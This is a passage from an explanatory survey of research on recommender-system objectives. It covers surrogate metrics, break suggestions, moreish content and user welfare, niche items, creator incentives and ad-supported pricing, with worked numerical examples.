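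Pinterest initially applied its penalty for abandoned Pins to any Pin that people closed within a second. Overall results for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed engagement and retention declining among less active users. These users tend to decide faster, so Pinterest cut their limit to half a second. In a month-long test of the new version, the trends in active users were positive for both groups.

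### Helping the people most likely to leave

Platforms can also change who benefits from the ranking. Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job-matching service, recommends candidates to recruiters, who can then message them. Ranking candidates by their chance of a match gives most of the attention to people who already get plenty.

*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* describes a rule that raises the scores of candidates who have recently had fewer than three messages. The rule applies only when a match is reasonably likely, and the boost shrinks as a candidate appears near the top of more recruiters' lists. The experiment ran for four weeks in late 2025, with about 3,000 recruiters using each ranking.

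The odds that a candidate would not log in during the test were 4.3% lower with the new rule. The reported p-value of 0.128 implies a plausible range from about 10% lower to 1% higher. The service randomly assigned recruiters, rather than candidates, to the two groups, and more than half of the candidates appeared to recruiters in both groups, which probably made any effect look smaller. The researchers found no sign that more companies left.

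The rule also relies on a correlation between getting few messages and leaving. Some candidates who get few messages may have stopped looking for a job, and more messages wouldn't keep them. The researchers did not check whether the boosted candidates received more messages.

### Suggesting a break

Platforms may sometimes keep users for longer by showing them less. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, Saig and Rosenfeld model use and interest with predator-prey equations from ecology, where use is the predator and interest is the prey. Use depends on interest but also depletes it, so too much use leaves no interest to sustain it.

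Let λ be how often a user asks for content, z their interest (between 0 and 1), and p the share of requests that the platform answers by suggesting a break. Then

dλ/dt = −αλ + (1 − p)βzλ

dz/dt = γz(1 − z) − (1 − p)δzλ.

Here α is how fast the habit fades, β is how strongly recommendations reinforce it, γ is how fast interest recovers and δ is how fast use wears it down. In the long run, both rates of change settle at zero. The first equation then gives z = α/((1 − p)β), and the second gives

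λ = (γ/δ)(1 − z)/(1 − p).

The number of requests is highest at p = 1 − 2α/β, or at p = 0 if that value is negative. People whose habit fades slowly and who respond strongly to recommendations should therefore get the most breaks. The table shows a user with α/β = 0.4, in units where γ/δ = 1.

| Share of requests answered with a break, p | Interest, z | Requests, λ | Items shown, (1 − p)λ |
|---|---|---|---|
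| 0 | 0.40 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.556 | 0.333 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Answering a fifth of requests with a break raises the number of requests, λ, by 4%. But λ includes the requests answered with a break, and the number of items shown falls by a sixth. In the model, breaks always reduce the long-run number of items shown, because that number is (γ/δ)(1 − z) and breaks raise z. A platform paid for each ad view would therefore have no reason to suggest breaks, but one judged by how often people open the app might.

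To find the best break rate p for each person, the platform tries a few rates on small groups of users. It trains a model to predict how much each person would use the service at each rate, fits the curve for λ to those predictions and finds the p at which the curve peaks. The curve depends only on α/β and γ/δ, so with perfect predictions, data from two break rates (one of which can be zero) would be enough.

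Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method for suggesting breaks on simulated users based on MovieLens film ratings. It increased use by 6.0% compared with no breaks. A simple rule that suggested a break whenever use passed a fixed limit increased use by 5.7% with the best limit, but a slightly lower limit reduced use. The simulated users followed a step-by-step version of the equations the method is based on, so these results are weak evidence of how real people would respond.

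### Predicting the result of a long test

A platform usually has to decide whether to launch a change to its recommender before it can see the long-run effect, so it relies on a *surrogate*, a short-run measurement used to predict that effect. The simplest surrogate is the short-run value of the metric the company cares about, such as days of use in the first week to predict days of use over six months. Sigerson and colleagues call this an *autosurrogate*.

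A *surrogate index* combines several measurements. The company uses past data to fit a model that predicts the long-run outcome from early behaviour. It then applies the model to everyone in a new test and compares the average predictions for the two groups. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind this method:

- *Unconfoundedness*: the test assigns people to groups at random, at least among people with the same recorded characteristics.
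- *Surrogacy*: once we know a person's early behaviour and characteristics, knowing their group tells us nothing more about the long-run outcome.
- *Comparability*: the same early behaviour predicts the same long-run outcome in the new test as in the past data.

A permanent change to a ranking breaks the surrogacy assumption because it keeps affecting people after the early measurements end. If the prediction model is wrong, the index is wrong too (*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, 2026). Researchers also usually calculate margins of error as if the model's coefficients were known, which can make a bad prediction look precise. To correct for the model's average error, they can measure it among the people who joined the test first, whose long-run outcomes are already known.

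Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop agreed that the autosurrogate, which is the long-term metric measured over a shorter period, is often hard to beat. If the goal is average use over two months, use in the first two weeks is part of that average. The test also measures the autosurrogate directly, so nobody has to assume that a correlation in past data reflects cause and effect. Managers can understand why it changed, which they often can't with a complicated index.

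Shorter tests also let a platform run more of them. In the Netflix comparison described earlier, predictions from two-week tests identified 65% of the versions that deserved a launch. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need to run about 50% more tests to make up for the versions it missed, while two-week tests could let it run up to four times as many.

The autosurrogate works badly for some goals. Monthly active users has no obvious one-week equivalent, and people book travel too rarely for a week of bookings to be very informative. The autosurrogate can also fail when engagement and revenue conflict. Early revenue overstates the long-run gain from extra ads, as it did at Pandora. It understates the gain from a discount, because the company loses money first and earns it back only if the customer stays.

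### Discounts at The Boston Globe

In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) tested discounts on digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe*. In August 2018, 806 of about 45,000 subscribers received an eight-week discount, from $6.93 a week to $4.99. This cost the *Globe* $15.52 per discounted subscriber. To earn that back, the *Globe* needed each of them to stay a little over two weeks longer at full price than they would have without the discount.

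The researchers used the results to work out who should get a discount, then compared ways of choosing by actual revenue after 18 months. Choosing people to maximise revenue over the first one to six months was not detectably better than giving nobody a discount. Choosing them with a surrogate index was better, as long as the index used at least two months of data. An index based on only one month could not include anyone's reaction to the price going back up.

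The index combined early revenue with the articles people read. An index based on revenue alone did about as well, though the comparison was imprecise, so much of the benefit may have come from learning how early payments predict later ones. Using the full index instead of waiting for the true 18-month figures cost an estimated $8 per subscriber, with a plausible range from a loss of $24 to a gain of $5.

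The chosen policy gave discounts to many of the subscribers most likely to cancel, but also to some with a very low predicted risk. The benefit of a discount depends on how much it changes a person's behaviour, so the people most likely to cancel were not always the best to target. For the same reason, the job-matching rule could fail even if it correctly identifies who is likely to leave.

### How a surrogate can choose the wrong change

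Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, describe a common problem for streaming services. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions, so a model based on past data will overestimate the effect of extra viewing on retention. If a change makes loyal subscribers watch much more and others slightly less, the model can even predict higher retention when retention will fall.

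For example, suppose that half of a service's subscribers have plenty of free time. They watch ten hours a week, and 98% renew each month. The other half are busy. They watch two hours a week, and 80% renew each month. The first group watches eight more hours a week and its renewal rate is 18 percentage points higher, so the company's index adds 2.25 points for each hour.

A streaming company tests two changes to its recommender, one that promotes long series and one that promotes short episodes. Subscribers with free time renew 98% of the time under either change, but whether busy subscribers renew depends on whether they can find something to watch. For busy subscribers, watching 0.2 hours more or less changes retention by two percentage points.

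| | Hours, people with free time | Hours, busy people | Average hours | Retention predicted by the index | Actual retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 89.0% | 89% |
| Long series | 11.0 | 1.8 | 6.4 | 89.9% | 88% |
| Short episodes | 9.6 | 2.2 | 5.9 | 88.8% | 90% |

The index favours long series over short episodes, even though long series lose subscribers and short episodes keep them. More data of the same kind would not correct this, because the index already describes past subscribers perfectly. The autosurrogate gives the right answer here. A randomised test with about 16,000 people in each group, run until the first renewal, would have an 80% chance of detecting the one-point loss.

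### Learning from past experiments

A company can also build its index from earlier experiments. Random assignment gives both groups about the same amount of free time, so if a change affects early viewing and later retention, free time can't explain the link. Bibaut and colleagues also let the effect of extra viewing depend on how much people already watch. In the example, the index could then give an extra hour a lot of weight at two hours a week and none at ten.

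Chance differences between the groups in an experiment can also distort the measured relationship between viewing and retention. If one group happens to include more people with free time, it will have both more viewing and better retention even if the change being tested does nothing. Sigerson and colleagues note that a company would find strong relationships between metrics even in experiments that split people at random and changed nothing. One solution is to divide each experiment in two and measure the effect on viewing in one half and the effect on retention in the other, so that chance differences in one half are unrelated to those in the other.

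Learning an index takes many long experiments, and few companies have enough. There must be at least as many experiments as the index has components, and they must resemble the change being tested. An index learned from experiments on notifications, for example, may be badly wrong about the effect of a new ranking.

Even a good surrogate can stop predicting later use once teams try to raise it. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds that use on day 7 predicts use on day 60. A team could then raise day-7 use by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but a visit prompted by a notification is weaker evidence that someone likes the service than an unprompted one. This breaks the comparability assumption, because the same early behaviour no longer predicts the same later use. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company can't validate a surrogate without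 running at least some long experiments.

### Engagement or revenue?

In practice, a platform's objective depends largely on which team runs the system. Teams that rank content usually measure engagement. *SWIM* (2026) reports a seven-day test on the main feed of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 400 million daily users. Time in the app rose by 0.35% and a seven-day retention measure rose by 0.05%. The Pinterest papers also report time spent and active users, but not revenue.

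Advertising and shopping systems are designed more directly to increase revenue. *CS3* (2026) reports that a new advertising recommender raised revenue by 1.4% to 8.4% in three settings. At the shopping site Shopee, the new system in *UniRec* (2026) increased orders by 4.8% and sales value by 5.6%. Of the systems in this section, only the one at *The Boston Globe* was explicitly designed to increase long-run revenue, and it chose discounts rather than articles.

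A company that divides the work this way can miss the choice that earns the most in the long run, such as item B in the three-item example, unless it also estimates how much future income it loses when a user leaves.

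## When more use leaves users worse off

Pinterest and Kuaishou judge their recommenders partly by how many people come back. Because people choose to come back, this is some evidence that a service is worth having, but people also make choices they would rather not have made. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A host who sees the bowl empty may refill it, even if the guest hoped it would go away. Even a platform that wants only to please its users can make the same mistake, because it sees what they do but not how much they benefit.

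### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to continue.

The deliberate self gets an average value of v from each item while it is interested. After each item it stays interested with probability q, and once it loses interest it gets no more value. Every item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content and q its *span*.

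The deliberate self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user continues only while the impulsive self keeps reaching for the next item. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a cost of W. Hence

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app. It knows about the impulsive self and stays away if the visit would have negative utility.

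Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and the platform gradually makes its content more moreish.

| Moreishness, p | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Use rises by half while the user's benefit disappears. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, maximising the length of visits always leaves the user with no benefit from them. A platform that tracked only session length would see it rise steadily and then suddenly collapse. This may explain why some of the heaviest users delete their accounts.

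### Which changes help users

Other changes to the content have different effects. The next table starts from the second row of the last one, with p = 0.5.

| Change | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 4 |
| Higher value (v = 1.7) | 11 | 6 |
| Longer span (q = 0.95) | 21 | 9 |
| More moreish (p = 0.8) | 14 | 1 |
| Longer span, lower value (q = 0.95, v = 1.2) | 21 | 3 |
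| More moreish, higher value (p = 0.8, v = 1.9) | 14 | 5 |

Raising the value of each item helps the user but doesn't change session length, so a team that tests only for session length would see no reason to do it.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if maximising use gives users less than they could have had, the chosen content must either be more moreish than the content that would serve users best, or have a longer span and a lower value. The second case, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough, can happen even to a user with no impulsive self. Maximising use is nearly optimal for users if none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

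Content that is more moreish can leave users better off if it is also more enjoyable. Suppose v starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.04 for each increase of 0.1 in p. Utility then climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, before falling to zero at about p = 0.9, where the user sees almost 19 items per visit. Longer sessions therefore mean happier users only until p reaches 0.5, after which they mean less happy ones.

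The number of options on the screen also affects how much people use the system and how much they benefit. If each thumbnail independently has a 20% chance of tempting the impulsive self, at least one of five will do so 67% of the time. More options also give the deliberate self a better selection. In calculations by Kleinberg and colleagues, the number of options that maximises use tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, although they also construct a case where it is lower.

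### How a platform could tell the difference

A platform needs data beyond session length to distinguish long span from high moreishness. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people after a visit how they feel about it. If satisfaction rises with the length of the visit and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. A platform could also measure the effect of autoplay. If turning it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

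The number of people who visit is another clue to whether users are worse off. Suppose the value of users' time elsewhere, W, is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, and v and q are as in the first example. At p = 0, everyone visits and sees 10 items. At p = 0.83, each visitor sees 15 items, but half the users stay away, so total use falls by a quarter. A company would therefore choose the moreish content if it measured use per visitor, but not if it measured total use.

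Total use is a poor measure of users' welfare if few people are close to quitting. If W ranges only from 0.5 to 1, everyone still visits at p = 0.83 and total use rises by half, but average utility per visit falls from 7.5 to 3.75.

### Do people want to use these services so much?

The best evidence of unwanted use comes from experiments that help people cut down. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some could set daily time limits for their apps, which reduced their use of social media, YouTube and web browsers by about 16%. People who were already using their apps as much as they wanted would have had no reason to set limits that reduced their use. Others were paid to cut down for three weeks and still used the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit.

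The researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the use they studied. This estimate depends on their economic model and covers more than recommended content, so it doesn't measure the share of any one feed that people would rather skip. The fall in use after people set limits is firmer evidence, though most use continued.

Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media altogether seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. In a much larger experiment, Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. Compared with people who left for only one week, those who left Facebook improved by 0.06 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and those who left Instagram improved by 0.04. The Facebook improvement would move a typical person from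 the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

These results make it hard to treat every extra hour on social media as a benefit to users, but they don't show that it is useless to them. In the survey described earlier, the median Facebook user wanted about $31 to give it up for a month, and people may value news or contact with friends for reasons other than their mood.

### Hidden gems

A user with no impulsive self can also end up worse off, because the platform may never discover what they would love. In the model of Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, a platform shows two items per period and the user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 on average to everyone. Niche items are worth −1 to most people and a great deal to a few fans. Their average value over all users is zero, so if 1% of users are fans, niche items are worth 99 to each fan. Tastes also vary at random from item to item, so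 people sometimes pick a type they usually dislike.

When both items shown are popular, a user picks one of them 84.5% of the time. Replacing one with a niche item lowers this to 75.5% for most users and raises it to almost 100% for fans. Measured engagement for a fan rises by about 15 percentage points, while the fan's benefit per period rises from 1.9 to 99. The platform records one choice per period, however much the user enjoyed it. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by never showing niche items to anyone.

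They propose showing one item of each type at first, then switching to popular items once a user's choices make the user less likely to be a fan than at the start. About 91% of users who aren't fans reveal this in the first period by not picking the niche item. The table compares this policy with always showing popular items, for the case where fans are very rare.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in user utility |
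|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform can nearly maximise both because the test lowers each user's engagement only slightly, for a little over one period, while fans benefit in every later period. The popular item shown alongside also makes the test much safer than the experiments in Bastani and colleagues' model, where the customer sees one product at a time. Besbes and colleagues get similar results in simulations where the platform doesn't know how tastes are distributed, as long as niche items appeal to few enough people.

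The 53% gain is an average. All of it goes to the fans, and everyone else loses slightly. The figure also depends on the assumption that rarer fans are proportionally keener. A group half the size with the same enthusiasm would add half as much.

Users never leave in this model, but the result changes if they can. Suppose 1% of users are fans, the discount factor is 0.99, and users leave for good the first time they pick neither item. Always showing popular items then yields a discounted total of 5.16 choices per user. Testing for fans raises this total to about 100 for fans, who almost never leave, but lowers it to 4.56 for other users. The average is 5.51, so a platform that maximises long-run engagement would now run the test. When users can leave, the length of their stay reflects some of the benefit that a count of choices does not measure.

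### What creators produce

A ranking rule also affects what creators make. In *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier model creators who compete for engagement and can invest in both quality and tricks such as clickbait. Users put up with a trick only if the content is good enough to make up for it, so quality and trickery tend to rise together. The researchers found the same pattern in Twitter data.

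In the model, making tricks harder for creators to use can lower the average quality of what users see, because creators who use fewer tricks need less quality to compensate. The model also has cases where ranking by engagement leaves users worse off than recommending items at random. Once creators have adjusted, ranking by quality can even produce more engagement than ranking by engagement. As with YouTube's switch to watch time, a small test would miss this effect.

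*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a platform that divides viewers' attention between posts and ads. In the model, creators work harder for a larger audience, so the platform can use attention either to earn money from advertisers or to motivate creators. It may show people posts that aren't worth their time because the extra audience leads the creator to make better posts, and other viewers enjoy those enough to sit through more ads.

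A planner who cared only about viewers and showed no ads would also make irrelevant recommendations, so such recommendations do not prove that a platform puts its revenue ahead of its users.

### Comparing revenue with welfare

The platform in this model doesn't know how much each viewer values good content, so it can't turn all of the viewers' benefit into ad income, and it gives too little weight to the part it can't capture. If it did know, it would choose the same posts as the planner but add ads until viewers gained nothing from visiting. Chen and colleagues prove that if viewing costs are low and creators gain less and less from each extra viewer, the ad-funded platform excludes some creators whom the planner would include. No creator gets a larger audience than under the planner, and total quality in each category is no higher.

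Ad funding hurts niche subjects most. A category survives under the planner if the average viewer values quality enough, given the size of the audience and the ability of the best creator. Under ad funding, even the viewer who values quality least must value it enough. Suppose these values are spread evenly from 5 to 7, and a creator's reward grows with the square root of the audience. The average value is 6 and the lowest is 5, so a category needs a 44% larger audience to survive on ads than under the planner.

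Many services sell subscriptions as well as ads, which gives them another reason to show too many ads. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim, 2026) models an ad that earns r and annoys a user by θd, where θ measures how much that user cares about quality. Showing the ad benefits society overall only if r exceeds θd. But annoying ads on the cheaper plan make people more willing to pay for the expensive one, so the platform shows some ads that do more harm than they earn.

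For example, suppose θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a service offers one film of quality 2 and one ad with r = 0.4 and d = 1. The ad is worth showing only to users with θ below 0.4. The service makes the most profit by charging 0.3 for a plan with the ad and 1.0 for an ad-free plan.

| Users | What they get | What would be best for society |
|---|---|---|
| θ below 0.3 | Nothing | Film with the ad |
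| 0.3 to 0.4 | Film with the ad | Film with the ad |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | Film with the ad | Film without the ad |
| θ above 0.7 | Film without the ad | Film without the ad |

Thirty per cent of users see an ad that harms them by more than the revenue it earns, but a ban on ads would leave no user better off and many worse off. The service would then sell only the ad-free plan, still for 1.0, and users with θ below 0.5 would not buy it.

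The two papers report different effects when advertising becomes more profitable. In Chen and colleagues' model, attention becomes too valuable to use as a way of motivating creators, so the platform pays its best creators money instead and makes fewer irrelevant recommendations. Ichihashi and colleagues find that the platform invests less in quality, because better content on the cheap plan gives people less reason to pay for the expensive one. Both effects could occur at the same company, which might match people with content more accurately while investing less in its quality. The result on quality depends on customers having different tastes. Ichihashi and colleagues note that an earlier model by Choi and Jeon, in which all consumers are alike, gives the opposite result for services that combine ads with subscriptions.

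For AI assistants, Zhang and colleagues add the user's benefit from each answer to the company's revenue. They prove that maximising this total leads to the same choice as maximising revenue alone whenever one kind of answer is sufficiently more profitable than the other. With a discount factor of 0.95, the difference has to exceed 40U, where U is the most a user can gain or lose in one period.

This guarantee is weak because it covers only cases where the user's benefit is small compared with the revenue. For the user about to subscribe in the earlier example, an ad-free answer is worth at most 1.46 more to the company than one with an ad, so the theorem applies only if U is below 0.037, or about 7% of what a subscriber brings in per period. It leaves open whether revenue and welfare agree when the user's benefit is larger.

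### Does the possibility of leaving protect users?

Users' ability to leave protects them in several of these models. Calvano and colleagues prove that a platform must keep a sufficiently valuable user satisfied on most visits. In the two-selves model, the platform can't push a user's utility below zero, because the user would quit. In the example with niche items, the platform looks for what users love because it could otherwise lose them.

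But users leave only when the alternative is better, so being able to leave guarantees them only as much as that alternative offers. When outside options ranged from 0.5 to 1, average utility halved without any user leaving. The threat of leaving also has little influence on a company when departures rarely cost it money. Pandora's listeners did respond to extra ads, but so few left that the ads still raised revenue.

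The minimum depends on users judging the service correctly. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people can estimate what a visit is worth, though they needn't know p or q. Suppose p is 0.85 but the user thinks it is 0.75. They expect to gain 2 from each visit but actually lose 0.67, and they keep coming back for almost 16 items at a time. This kind of mistake is realistic, since Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems.

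Some people know that a service is bad for them but still wouldn't gain by leaving while others stay. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) ran experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students. By the usual measure, the students benefited from both apps, but the benefit became a loss once the researchers counted the harm of being left out. Many users would have preferred that the apps not exist.

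People can respond to poor service without understanding what is wrong with it. Bing's users searched less after getting worse results, although nobody told them the ranking had changed. Attentive users can also protect inattentive ones if a platform has to treat everyone alike. Personalisation weakens that protection because it lets the platform improve the service just for users who would otherwise leave.

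### Could maximising revenue be better for users than maximising engagement?

Revenue that depends on what users think the service is worth could give a platform a reason to offer content that people are glad to have seen. In the first two-selves example, a platform that charges advertisers per view earns most at p = 0.83, where visits are longest and worthless to the user. A platform that charges users per visit can charge at most the utility of the visit, so it earns most at p = 0, where that utility is 5.

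Users may not keep the benefit. If the platform knows a visit is worth 5 to a user, it can charge 5 and leave the user with no net gain, just as the engagement-maximising platform does. Users gain from its better content only if competition or the platform's uncertainty about what they would pay keeps the price down.

Advertising can sometimes help users by interrupting a binge. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a suggested break as an item with low value and low moreishness that doesn't satisfy the user's interest, and an ad might work in the same way. If one item in five is an ad with no value or moreishness, the utility of a user at p = 0.83 rises from 0 to 0.5, because the deliberate self gets more chances to stop. At p = 0.5, the same ads cut utility from 4 to 1.8. In Facebook's experiment, ads reduced the time people spent on the service but not how much they valued it. Some of the lost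 time may have been worth little to them, though there are other explanations. A platform could cancel the benefit of ads by making the rest of its content more moreish.

The same uncertainty applies to the three-item example, where a platform that maximises long-run revenue shows B and one that maximises engagement shows C. If C keeps users longer because they value it, they are worse off when the platform shows B. If C keeps them longer because they find it hard to stop using, B may be better for them. Revenue and retention are the same in both cases.
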